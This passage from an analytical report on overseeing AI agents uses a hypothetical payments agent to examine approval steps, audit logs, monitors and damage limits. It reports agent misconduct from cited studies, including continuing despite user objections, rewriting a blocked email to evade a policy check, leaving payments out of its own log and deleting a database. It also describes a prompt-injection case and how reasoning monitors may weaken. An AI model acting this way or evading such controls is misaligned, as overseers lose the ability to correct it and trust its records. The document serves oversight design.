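An execution check can allow a payment, refuse it or refer it to a person. Referral is most useful where no program can test what matters, such as whether the company owes the money. The agent then waits for approval, which protects the company only if the person spots a bad payment and stops it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

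### What an approval step needs

Something other than the agent has to decide when to ask for human approval. The model's low confidence is not a safe trigger, because a thief can reword an invoice until the model is confident. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that policy should fix which actions need approval and attach the requirement to particular tools, because a model can misjudge which actions are sensitive. For example, a rule can require approval for every payment to an unknown account number.

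The agent also has to wait for a person's answer before it acts. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents by how the interaction between person and agent failed. In 60, people had no real chance to stop a visible failure, because the agent worked too fast or never paused. In 42, someone tried to stop the agent or take over and could not, and in 25 of those the agent carried on despite the user's objections. An approval step in the bank's software avoids both problems, since no money moves until somebody approves the payment.

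Reviewers need to know what an action will do before they approve it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and uninformative approval prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of them. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A request to "Pay £2,480 to the printing firm" is also uninformative if it leaves out that the account number is new. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

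Approvers also need the skill to judge what they see. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that 36 people overseeing a coding agent ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A clerk could similarly spend five minutes checking the sums on a fraudulent invoice without making the phone call that would expose the fraud.

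Finally, reviewers need time and the freedom to refuse. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive at Basware, which sells invoice-processing software, writes that someone who gets a few hundred unexplained recommendations by lunchtime is only clicking. Basware profits from companies that want better-governed agents, but the payments agent's reviewer, who has 67 seconds per invoice, would be in much the same position. A reviewer also isn't really free to refuse if the manager counts payments per hour, or asks for a written reason for every refusal but not for approvals.

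### How often people catch errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. In approval steps, questioning an action often takes more effort than approving it. For example, a reviewer may be able to approve a payment with one click but have to make a phone call to question it.

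Some experiments find fairly low rates of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, found it in about 7% of cases, while help from AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though the study may have had too few cases to detect an effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found rates of no more than 9% among both West Point cadets and the general public. Its participants made their own identification before seeing the machine's advice, and the study counted how often they switched to a wrong answer. A clerk usually sees the agent's answer first, which may make an error harder to notice.

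Figures on people approving agents' actions look much worse. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. As with the clerks who rarely overrule the payments agent, a high approval rate proves little unless the reviewers are tested with planted errors.

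Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible reason for the drop, but testers who approve without reading also get through more prompts, so those who saw the command late may have been less careful from the start.

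Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in human review looking weak. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and a clerk guarding an employer's money might take more care. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is too low for a company to assume its own reviewers do well.

A study by a researcher with no product to sell supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action still approved 40% of these seven. Some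 may have wanted the extra help, since 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

Before AI agents were common, Ben Green examined 41 policy documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He found that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies also do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable and letting vendors and agencies shift blame onto junior staff. Much of the paper concerns software that advises judges and welfare officials, so its evidence applies more to people following recommendations than to people stopping agents in the middle of a task.

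### Reviewing 400 payments or 40

Suppose four of the payments agent's 400 daily payments are wrong. A clerk who spends the working day reviewing all 400 and catches 25% of the errors still lets three through. Suppose instead that an ordinary program picks out the 40 riskiest payments, such as those that are unusually large or go to new accounts, and these include three of the four errors. The clerk now has about 11 minutes for each payment and catches 80% of the three errors, or 2.4 on average. An average of 1.6 wrong payments a day still go out, made up of the 0.6 the clerk misses and the one outside the 40.

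If E is the number of errors, r the share of them among the reviewed payments, and c the share of those that the reviewer catches, the number left is

E × (1 − r × c)

| Review | r | c | Wrong payments left per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 payments | 100% | 25% | 3.0 |
| The 40 riskiest, with more care | 75% | 80% | 1.6 |
| The 40 riskiest, with no more care | 75% | 25% | 3.25 |
| 40 payments picked at random, with more care | 10% | 80% | 3.7 |

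These rates are invented, and the comparison depends on both r and c. If three of the four errors are among the 40, the clerk has to catch more than a third of those three to beat reviewing everything. At a catch rate of 17%, the rate of Anthropic's testers early in a session, 3.5 errors would remain.

Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In another of Yan's groups, a model reviewed the 18 actions first and passed only ten on to people for approval, including all seven that went too far. They approved 46% of the seven, so they did no better than people asked about everything. Claude Code's users, however, rejected 39% of the plans it presented, which suggests that they pay more attention to some requests than to others. But they may have rejected many of those plans because they wanted something different, rather than because they had spotted a danger.

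How well the work is ranked for review matters as much as who reviews it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, plausibly because the second system's errors were easier to pick out. A company could estimate r by also reviewing a random sample of the 360 payments that the ranking left out.

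Counting errors can also mislead when one costs far more than the others. Take the earlier mix of three £20 errors and one £2,500 payment to a thief. If the clerk reviews every invoice, the average loss is £1,920 a day. Reviewing only the riskiest 40 cuts this to £528 if the thief's invoice is among them. If the thief makes the invoice look ordinary enough to be left out, the loss is £2,512, even though fewer errors get through than under full review. The ranking should therefore weigh the size of the possible loss and use facts that a supplier cannot write, such as the age of the account number in the company's records.

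### Choosing among the agent's options

Even a careful reviewer may decide very little. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), from the AI lab of the bank Grupo Santander, defines selection power as the capacity to influence an outcome by shaping which options exist, which ones reach the decision-maker and how they are described.

Suppose the payments agent asks a clerk whether to pay the printing firm's new account today or on Friday. The clerk may think carefully about the cash balance and choose Friday. But the agent didn't offer the option of phoning the firm to check the account, so the thief still gets the money, three days later. The company's records would show an informed human decision. The Santander paper calls this "cosmetic alignment", where a system meets every procedural requirement but still steers the outcome through what it omits or emphasises.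 An agent can do this without any hidden aim if its model fails to generate the option that mattered.

The paper's remedy is to take the choice of options away from the agent. A program with fixed rules generates more options than needed, and the agent scores them and writes reasons for and against each one. A second program removes any that break the rules and selects from the rest partly at random. A final step shuffles the selected options and blocks the output if a required disclosure, such as the risk, is missing.

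De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tested the design on 15 simulated financial tasks while an adversarial agent tried to influence the selection. Attempts to exploit the order of options never succeeded. But with all the safeguards on, 45% of the attacks worked, and attacks that exaggerated the differences between scores were especially effective. The researchers conclude that the agent keeps some influence but can't guarantee the result it wants. The tests used few runs and a small pool of options, and no real people made the choices, so they provide little evidence that the design would protect a human decision-maker.

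The problem is easier to fix for invoices than for most work. A doubtful invoice has only a few sensible responses, so an ordinary program could always offer the clerk the same four options: pay it, hold it, phone the supplier on the number in the company's records, or reject it. No such list exists for choosing one supplier out of thousands or drafting a treatment plan. For such tasks, reviewers could write down their own preference before they see the agent's, as the participants did in *What is Human in Judgment?*, though this takes up some of the time the agent saves.

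### Remedies and their evidence

Showing reviewers the consequences of an action can improve approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and may send the auditor only the totals. Text planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file.

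The team had 80 unpaid volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests. Volunteers who saw only a short description approved 55% of the harmful requests. Approval fell to 43% in a second group, who saw the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% in a third, who also saw the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, plus a sentence on their combined effect, and approved 24%.

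The extra information raised the median decision time from 16 seconds with the short description to 33 seconds with the fullest display. Approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance, and the team did not register its analysis in advance. More seriously, the benefit might not last in ordinary work. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, while only three of the 40 riskiest payments are wrong, and people who rarely see a bad request may stop looking for one.

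Yan tested another popular remedy, having people set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group stopped fewer of the seven unrequested actions than the people who approved everything one by one. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's explicit approval. A "never" rule blocks an action automatically, but few people were willing to set one.

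A record of past approvals isn't a good substitute for a rule either. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They recommend that tools avoid treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. For example, if a payments system stopped asking about a supplier after ten approvals, it could be treating a tired clerk's habit as permission for future payments.

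Agents can also stop before they take a doubtful step, which Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian of Brown University call informed abstention. The agent withholds its next tool call, states what is missing, and then asks the user a question, makes one limited check, or hands over to a person. It does this when a required detail is absent, when it can't confirm a fact it depends on, or when nobody has authorised a binding step. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that common tests of agents discourage such pauses, since an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that checked it.

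They tested the idea on seven models in 144 simulated scenarios in staff administration and server management. In 120 of them, something necessary was missing, and in the other 24 the user had supplied it. Telling the models in a prompt to pause had erratic effects. GPT-4o, for example, completed only one of the 24 legitimate tasks, down from 19. When a program around the tools enforced the pauses, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous actions, depending on the model, and the agents completed 75% to 92% of the legitimate tasks.

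Part of that program is ordinary code that checks for missing details, and a company can verify that code. A second language model judges whether the user has really authorised a step, so that part is not strictly enforceable. But abstention can improve the question the reviewer gets. For example, a clerk who reads "the account number differs from the one on file, and nobody has confirmed the change" knows whom to phone.

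A company could also replace the human reviewer with a model. In Anthropic's test, human testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while its automated check blocked 89.0%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. The check does not read the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to cause a bad decision. Hossain and colleagues likewise build their display from recorded events and ignore the agent's account.

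But Anthropic reported in its earlier post that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases of the agent overstepping its instructions, usually because the check treated something the user had said as broader consent than the user had given. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That is reasonable when careful experts make rare decisions, but Anthropic's own experiment gives no reason to expect the same care from someone reviewing hundreds of requests.

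Developers seem to rely on human approval less than the public debate suggests. Of the 35 IBM developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency*, 15 had fixed some of the agent's actions, responses or output formats in advance, and 14 validated its work, often with a second model. Only seven had people confirm or revise its actions. Seventeen worried that controls built on AI were inconsistent, and one called such a control "another point of failure". The interviews cover a single company and describe what developers do, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether those controls work.

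### What weak approval means for both positions

Weak human approval is a serious problem for bounded use, whose supporters rely on fixed checks for whatever a program can test and often on people for the rest. If the company's clerks catch a quarter of the errors, the company should count on approval to remove only that quarter and use fixed limits to deal with the rest. A clerk who approved the thief's invoice after a minute's glance may also be blamed for a failure caused by the way the company designed the process.

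The same evidence counts against exclusion rules that let a person see the AI's advice before deciding, as the Illinois therapy law and the California insurance law do. If licensed professionals accept wrong recommendations as readily as Anthropic's testers accepted dangerous commands, these rules mostly change who signs the decision. A legal duty to provide human oversight has the same weakness unless someone checks that the overseers catch errors.

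Exclusion avoids the problem when people do the work without the agent's recommendation, or have evidence the agent does not control, as in the nuclear false alarm. Bounded use can also avoid it when the agent gets only tasks where fixed limits keep the harm tolerable even if the reviewer approves everything. But exclusion gives up much of the saving, and bounded use rules out many of the tasks for which companies want agents.

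Green rejects both blind trust in reviewers and a blanket ban on algorithms. He proposes that a government agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy should not be used, even with a person in charge. Companies and regulators could adopt the evidence requirement now. A health insurer, for example, could mix fictional patient files containing errors in with the real ones. If doctors approve most of these files, the rule that a doctor must decide gives patients little protection.

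## What must be recorded and seen

Clerks will miss some of the payments agent's errors, so the company will sometimes learn of one from a supplier whose money never arrived, and someone will have to work out what happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists auditability among its principles for agents, which means authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during its work and afterwards. They can use the model's inputs and outputs, its tool calls, changes in other systems, handovers between agents, and the model's written reasoning.

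### Layers of evidence

An investigator with a full copy of the model's inputs can prove that the printing firm's invoice contained an unfamiliar account number or a thief's hidden instruction. The outputs include whatever the agent told the company about the job. Neither the inputs nor the outputs prove that money moved, since a model can report a payment that the bank rejected.

Tool calls show more directly what an agent did, but a log of them is useful only if it includes the details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that lists a database call without the query or the data returned. It also describes an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log included only the successful email, an auditor would not see the failed attempt, which is needed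 to judge whether the agent was correcting a mistake or looking for a way around the rule.

The bank's statement is the best evidence that the company paid, because the agent has no part in writing it, but it is weak evidence of who caused the payment. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a mail server has delivered four emails from an agent's account but the agent's log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

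Logs leave out delegation more often than any other layer. In another example from Nian and colleagues, one agent hands a task to a second, which uses an outside add-on to fetch sensitive data, and the log names only the second agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same problem with payments. Separate agents plan, look things up and carry out the payment, each with its own fragment of the log, so when an error occurs nobody can tell which agent caused it. Sharma and Shah point out that a trace may contain every call and still not show which delegation permitted it. Under the Singapore Consensus, whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents is responsible for keeping their records coherent.

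Investigators can recover a little of this without logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes. In tests with four to six agents, it traced 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When the testers removed every agent's identity, it scored only 22% to 24% at naming the right agent, though the other methods scored 4% at most. The method can't establish whether an action broke a rule, and Nian and colleagues don't offer it as a substitute for logging.

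The last layer is the reasoning that many models write out before they act. It bears more directly on why the agent acted than the other layers do, but a model can leave out what influenced it, as happened in tests that Adewumi and colleagues cite.

### Tests of a good record

A company can judge its records by asking whether they are complete, independent, attributable, timely and intelligible.

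A record is complete if every effect leaves an entry. Gaps are unlikely to be random, because a payment that takes an unusual route around the log is also more likely to be a wrong payment. The company can test completeness by checking that every payment on the bank's statement has a log entry and every log entry has a payment. Entries also need the right fields. Nian and colleagues prove that if a log lacks one field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events it contains. For example, payment entries without account numbers can't be used to tell whether the agent paid strangers.

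A record is independent if the agent cannot write to it. The usual substitute is a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later change breaks the chain, and a digital signature identifies the signer. But the chain does not reveal an entry that the harness, the software running the agent, never wrote. Zhao cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications. A chained log that the harness kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

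Zhao also proves that this weakness is unavoidable. If an agent makes a forbidden payment and leaves it out of its log, the log is identical to the one it would have produced without that payment. An auditor who has only the log can therefore never confirm that every payment was proper. Signatures don't change this, because the omission alters no signed entry. The proof assumes that an outside record, such as the bank's, is accurate and beyond the agent's control, which is reasonable for a bank but less so for a log that the agent's own developers maintain.

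The Five Eyes guidance gives a simpler reason to keep logs independent of the agent. In its example, an agent that installs software updates has broad access to the company's files. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it.

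An attributable record must lead to a person who can answer for the action, such as the clerk who approved a payment, the manager who gave the agent its permissions, or whoever wrote the rule that let the payment through. A name in a log can still be misleading. In Zhao's case, the agent's chat window records that a user clicked to confirm an email, but the separate system that issues approvals has no approval for that recipient and attachment. Zhao counts this as a violation if the approval log is complete. Even a proper approval would not show what the person understood.

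How quickly a record has to arrive depends on its use. Records for an annual audit can arrive months later, but the payments agent pays an invoice about every 67 seconds. If its records reach a monitor 15 minutes late, about 13 more payments worth £33,000 will have gone out, not counting those made in the time it takes to stop the agent.

Finally, someone who didn't build the agent has to be able to follow the record. A company could test this by giving a clerk from another department the records of an old payment and asking who got the money, for what, and on whose authority. If the clerk needs the developer's help to answer, the company would also have to rely on the developer when investigating the developer's own work.

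The strongest objection to these tests is privacy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a complete log may contain the full task, the model's reasoning and personal data, which makes it valuable to thieves. But the tests require a complete record only of effects, so the permanent record of a payment needs only a few fields, such as the amount, account, approval and time. Zhao likewise advises keeping only what the auditor's decision requires in the independent record. The company can store the full text of invoices and prompts separately, with tighter access, and delete it sooner.

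### Investigating one wrong payment

Suppose the company forbids payments to any account missing from its supplier records unless a clerk has approved the account number in a separate approval system. The bank does not enforce this rule. The agent sends a thief the £2,480 owed to the printing firm, and the firm complains 30 days later. The investigator collects five records.

| Record | Who or what writes it | Contents for this payment |
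|---|---|---|
| Agent's trace | The harness | Invoice with a new account number; matching order; a "yes" from a clerk's login in the chat window at 10:05 |
| Approval log | The approval system | No approval for the new account number |
| Statement | The bank | £2,480 to the new account at 10:06 |
| Supplier history | The accounts database | The firm's old account number, unchanged for three years |
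| Mail log | The mail server | A message from the firm's real address at 10:01 |

From these, the investigator can reconstruct the sequence to the minute and conclude that the payment broke the rule. From the trace alone, it would have seemed that a clerk had approved it. The trace also shows that the clerk was asked only "Pay the printing firm £2,480?" Responsibility therefore falls on both the clerk and whoever designed an approval prompt that omitted the account, the one fact that mattered.

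The investigator can't tell from the mail log whether the message came from the firm or from a thief who had broken into its mailbox, though the firm could probably find out. Nobody can recover what the clerk was thinking at 10:05. The investigator also can't be sure why the model went ahead after reading two different account numbers.

Now suppose the approval system lost its log for that morning. The missing approval might never have been given, or its record might have been lost with the log. Zhao calls such a case undecidable, and the auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure without accusing anyone of breaking the rule. Treating every gap as a violation would blame the clerk for a storage fault, even though it would discourage companies from losing logs.

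Confirming good behaviour takes much more evidence than proving a single breach. If the company claims that clerks approved every payment to a new account in March, the Tuesday payment refutes it. To confirm the claim, an auditor would have to start with the bank's list and match every payment to the supplier records or to an approval. At 1,000 new accounts a year, about 83 payments that month would need an approval. An ordinary program could run this check every evening and would have found the theft the same day.

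### Trace formats and audit records

OpenTelemetry is an open standard that lets different programs record traces in a common format. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define fields for an agent's name and version, the model requested and the model that answered, the temperature and the number of tokens. Software must record some of these when they are available, and others are only recommended. Recording the system instructions and messages is optional, so a company that accepts the defaults may not have kept the text of the thief's invoice. For an agent's run, the conventions don't require or recommend any fields for the responsible person, the rule that allowed an action or the grant of authority behind it.

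The conventions suit engineers looking for slow or failing software, who often need only a sample of traces. They specify which fields a program should supply early to help decide which traces to sample. An auditor needs the trace of the wrong payment, which a 10% sample would miss nine times in ten. The format was also still in development in May 2026, according to Greptime (2026), a database company. Greptime adds that recording every message as a separate event produced so many entries in long conversations that they were hard to search.

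Audit records must first show what authorized each action. A sample entry in *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) links a tool call to the user's session, the agent's plan, the permission it used and the version of the rules that allowed it. An investigator could then list every call that used a particular permission after the plan changed. *Authorization Architectures* also calls for recording the whole chain of delegation as it stood at the time of the call, and warns that links between each action and the information it was based on take the most resources to store and search.

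Standards for such records are unfinished. Zhao examined a September 2026 draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The draft's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A company could meet that minimum and still have no record of which account the agent paid. Legal duties to keep logs are coming too, but they don't determine which fields are needed for a particular claim.

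Concern about speed is not a good reason to delay keeping tamper-resistant records. Nian and colleagues report that a program that checked each call and wrote a signed, chained record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Only two of the existing approaches they compared gave records any protection against tampering.

The volume of the logs is a harder problem. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents produce very large logs, much of them repetitive, and that extracting anything useful is hard. Suppose the payments agent calls its model ten times per invoice, starting with a context of 10,000 characters that grows by 1,000 with each call after that. Saving the whole context every time takes 145,000 characters per invoice, or 58 million a day. Saving only the new text cuts this to 19,000 per invoice, or 7.6 million a day, without losing anything. Either log is cheap to store, but a person reading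 200 words a minute would need over 100 hours to read one day of the shorter one. The company needs programs that search the log, and a short summary of each payment for people to read.

Tools outside the monitored area are even harder to check, because there may be no log to search. The agencies warn that an agent's tools may operate beyond the reach of its monitoring, so a compromised agent could use them to smuggle data out, or a faulty tool could leak data unnoticed. If the payments agent sends scanned invoices to an outside service that reads the text, the company's trace shows the file sent and the text returned, but not whether the service kept the bank details. The company can require access to the service's logs in the contract, extract the text on its own machines, or drop the tool. Sending every outside call through a gateway helps only partly, because the gateway records what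 left the company but not what happened to it next.

### When watching becomes a control

A perfect record would not have stopped the £2,480 from leaving, and a trace of the PocketOS deletion would not have saved the database. Fatmi argues that monitoring tools can reconstruct events but can't determine which ones a system should have blocked. Good records still help a company improve its rules, because it can test new versions on the recorded cases.

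Monitoring works as a control when people or automated systems act on what it detects in time to prevent harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that monitors trigger an alert or a pause when an agent departs from its normal pattern, and that its permissions be cut automatically when it behaves unexpectedly.

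For example, a program could read the bank's records and suspend the agent's login after three payments to unfamiliar accounts within the same clock hour. Genuine new accounts turn up about four times a day. If they arrive at random, three will fall in the same hour about once every eight working days, and staff would have to deal with a needless suspension each time. A thief could still make two payments an hour without triggering a suspension, or 15 a day, worth £37,500. An execution check that refuses unapproved accounts would stop all of these payments.

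Alerts are more useful for problems that no rule covers. If the agent begins to pay every bill on the day it arrives, the daily total jumps well above the usual £1 million, and a program that compares the total with past weeks could pause the agent. The pause has to suspend the agent's access to the bank, because the agent might not follow a message asking it to stop. The program should also pause the agent when records stop arriving, because it can't detect anything unusual without them.

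An alert that only emails a clerk is a much weaker control. The clerk may be at lunch, and people who receive many false alarms learn to ignore them.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A monitor can also read the model's reasoning. If the payments agent writes that the new account number looks odd but the invoice is urgent, a program could hold the payment. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

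Later research casts doubt on how long this will last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that would make a model's written reasoning less revealing, which are solving problems without writing out any reasoning and controlling what the written reasoning contains. The first improved in models that were better at predicting text after their initial training, and with some changes to model design. The second could increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and with training on text generated by other models. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect stand-ins for how easily people can monitor a model, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues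 (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for detecting a problem than for ruling one out. If an agent writes about hiding a payment from the clerk, that is good grounds for pausing it, but a page of sensible remarks about purchase orders is weak evidence that the payment is sound. The company should log the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected, as the Singapore Consensus recommends, but no limit on the agent should depend on that reasoning being honest or complete.

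### Excluding what nobody can explain

Some supporters of exclusion would keep agents out of consequential work whenever nobody can explain their behaviour. The Five Eyes agencies say agents' decisions are often opaque, and ask organisations to use tools that reveal the reasoning behind them. Explanations are useful in practice because a company that doesn't know why its agent paid a thief's invoice can't predict which invoice will fool the agent next, and fixed limits cover only the harms that somebody anticipated.

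Fatmi replies that a company can govern what an agent does to the world without constraining or interpreting its reasoning. A check can block a £2,480 payment to a stranger's account, whatever led the model to propose it. Companies can't see into their clerks' minds either, and a clerk's explanation for paying the thief might be wrong or self-serving.

Investigators can run experiments on an agent that they can't run on a clerk. They can give the same model the same inputs a hundred times, with simulated tools so that no money moves. Suppose it pays the thief in 60 of those runs, but in only three of a hundred after they delete one sentence from the invoice. That sentence is very probably the cause. The experiment requires the full text the model received and the same version of the model, so the company must have switched on the optional fields in its traces, and the model's developer must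 not have retired that version. Investigators can find a cause that the company can act on this way, but not the model's reasons.

I think Fatmi has the stronger argument about payments, because the company's rules concern amounts, accounts and orders. The reply fails where the reason for an action helps determine whether it is right or wrong. A lender that rejects someone for low income and one that rejects the same person for their ethnicity produce the same effect, so a check on effects can't tell them apart. The lender could compare rejection rates between groups, but that would not tell the applicant why this application failed. Keeping an agent whose decisions can't be explained out of such work is therefore justified even if its logs are flawless. An agent that pays invoices should be kept out if nobody can reconstruct its payments.

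## Limiting and undoing damage

Even if a company can reconstruct every payment, it has still lost the money that left its account before anyone noticed the fault. Some controls are therefore designed to cap the damage from the agent's mistakes that the checks and the clerks miss, or to allow those mistakes to be undone.

### The most a failure can cost

Once an agent starts making bad payments, the loss grows until the payments stop. If it makes r payments a minute averaging a pounds each, and the company takes t_d minutes to detect the fault and another t_s to stop the agent, then

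loss ≤ r × a × (t_d + t_s)

or the spending limit, if that is lower. Suppose a fault makes the payments agent send a payment every 10 seconds, nearly seven times its normal pace, and the company needs 30 minutes to notice and cut it off. In that time 180 payments go out, worth £450,000 at the usual average of £2,500. If the bank refuses any payment that would take the past hour's total above £150,000, the agent reaches the limit in ten minutes and the loss stops at £150,000.

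The £450,000 figure assumes that staff notice within half an hour and that a faulty agent pays the usual amounts. If every payment were for the maximum of £10,000, the same half-hour would cost £1.8 million. The spending limit works without either assumption, but it resets every hour, so a fault that ran for three hours could take £150,000 in each.

| Failure | Loss without a spending limit | Loss with £150,000 per rolling hour |
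|---|---|---|
| A payment every 10 seconds for 30 minutes | £450,000 | £150,000 |
| A payment every 10 seconds for three hours | £2.7 million | £450,000 |
| Four wrong payments a day for 21 working days | £210,000 | £210,000 |

The slow failure in the last row never comes near the limit. If the company learns of the errors only when suppliers complain a month later, it loses more than it would in a half-hour runaway with the limit in place, and only faster detection reduces that loss.

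At its normal pace the agent pays out about £133,000 an hour, so a £150,000 limit leaves little room. If average-sized invoices arrived at random and the agent paid each one immediately, it would hit the limit in about one hour out of six. The surplus payments could wait, since few bills fall due within the hour. Hourly limits are much more awkward for work that comes in urgent bursts.

If a company's bank offers no hourly limit, the company can give the agent its own account with no overdraft and have an ordinary program top it up to £150,000 every hour. This is slightly weaker than a rolling limit, because a runaway agent could empty the account just before a top-up and again just after it, spending £300,000 in about 20 minutes.

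### Delays, staged releases and stops

Delayed settlement gives the company time to cancel. If the bank holds every payment for h minutes, whoever stops the agent can also cancel the payments still waiting, and the bound becomes

loss ≤ r × a × max(0, t_d + t_s − h)

A one-hour hold would prevent any loss from the 30-minute runaway, even without a spending limit. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions works the same way. But a hold helps only if someone or something checks the pending payments before it ends, because otherwise the thief still gets the money.

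Staged release gives a new version of the agent only a small share of the work at first. The company might give a new model 20 of the day's 400 invoices and have clerks check those 20 after payment, which takes two hours. If the new model gets 10% wrong, the clerks would see about two errors a day, compared with one every five days if the old model had handled the same number. Three days of these errors would cost £15,000, compared with £300,000 if the new model had handled all the invoices. The trial finds only faults that its small share of work can trigger, so a model that mishandles year-end credit notes would pass a trial in June.

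Automatic suspension and a manual stop shorten the time the agent has to do damage. The manual stop is for faults that no program recognises. Like a suspension, it should cut off the agent's access at the bank. The staff on duty need to know when to use it and have permission to do so without first finding a manager. They should also practise using it, because an untested stop may disable the wrong login.

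People may hesitate to stop the agent because clerks would need 40 hours to process its 400 daily invoices. In TechRadar, the Basware executive complains that very few deployment plans describe how to reduce an agent's authority, and proposes that an agent whose accuracy deteriorates go back to acting within thresholds or only giving advice. That is a useful intermediate step for the payments agent, which could keep preparing payments while clerks released the urgent ones.

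Someone other than the operator could also stop an agent. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests that withdrawing an agent's access to networks such as Visa and SWIFT could serve as a "de facto 'kill switch'". It describes a two-tier financial system that would ring-fence agents' money without restricting people's own financial freedom. The post argues that AI systems cannot act at a meaningful scale without financial access. That may be true of an agent trying to build up resources, but the agent that deleted the PocketOS database did not need financial access to do so.

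### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if a further action can restore the earlier state, such as cancelling a payment that the bank is still holding. An action is compensable if nobody can restore the earlier state but someone can make up for the damage. For example, if the agent pays the printing firm twice, the firm can send a refund or take £2,480 off its next bill. An action is irreversible if neither is possible, as when a thief has withdrawn the money and disappeared.

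All three examples begin with the same tool call. Whether the payment can be reversed also depends on how much time has passed and who received the money, although Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action itself. The agent cannot know when it pays whether the recipient is a thief, so the company should classify a payment by its worst plausible outcome. It might let the agent take reversible actions freely and compensable ones up to a budget, and require a fixed check for anything that could be irreversible.

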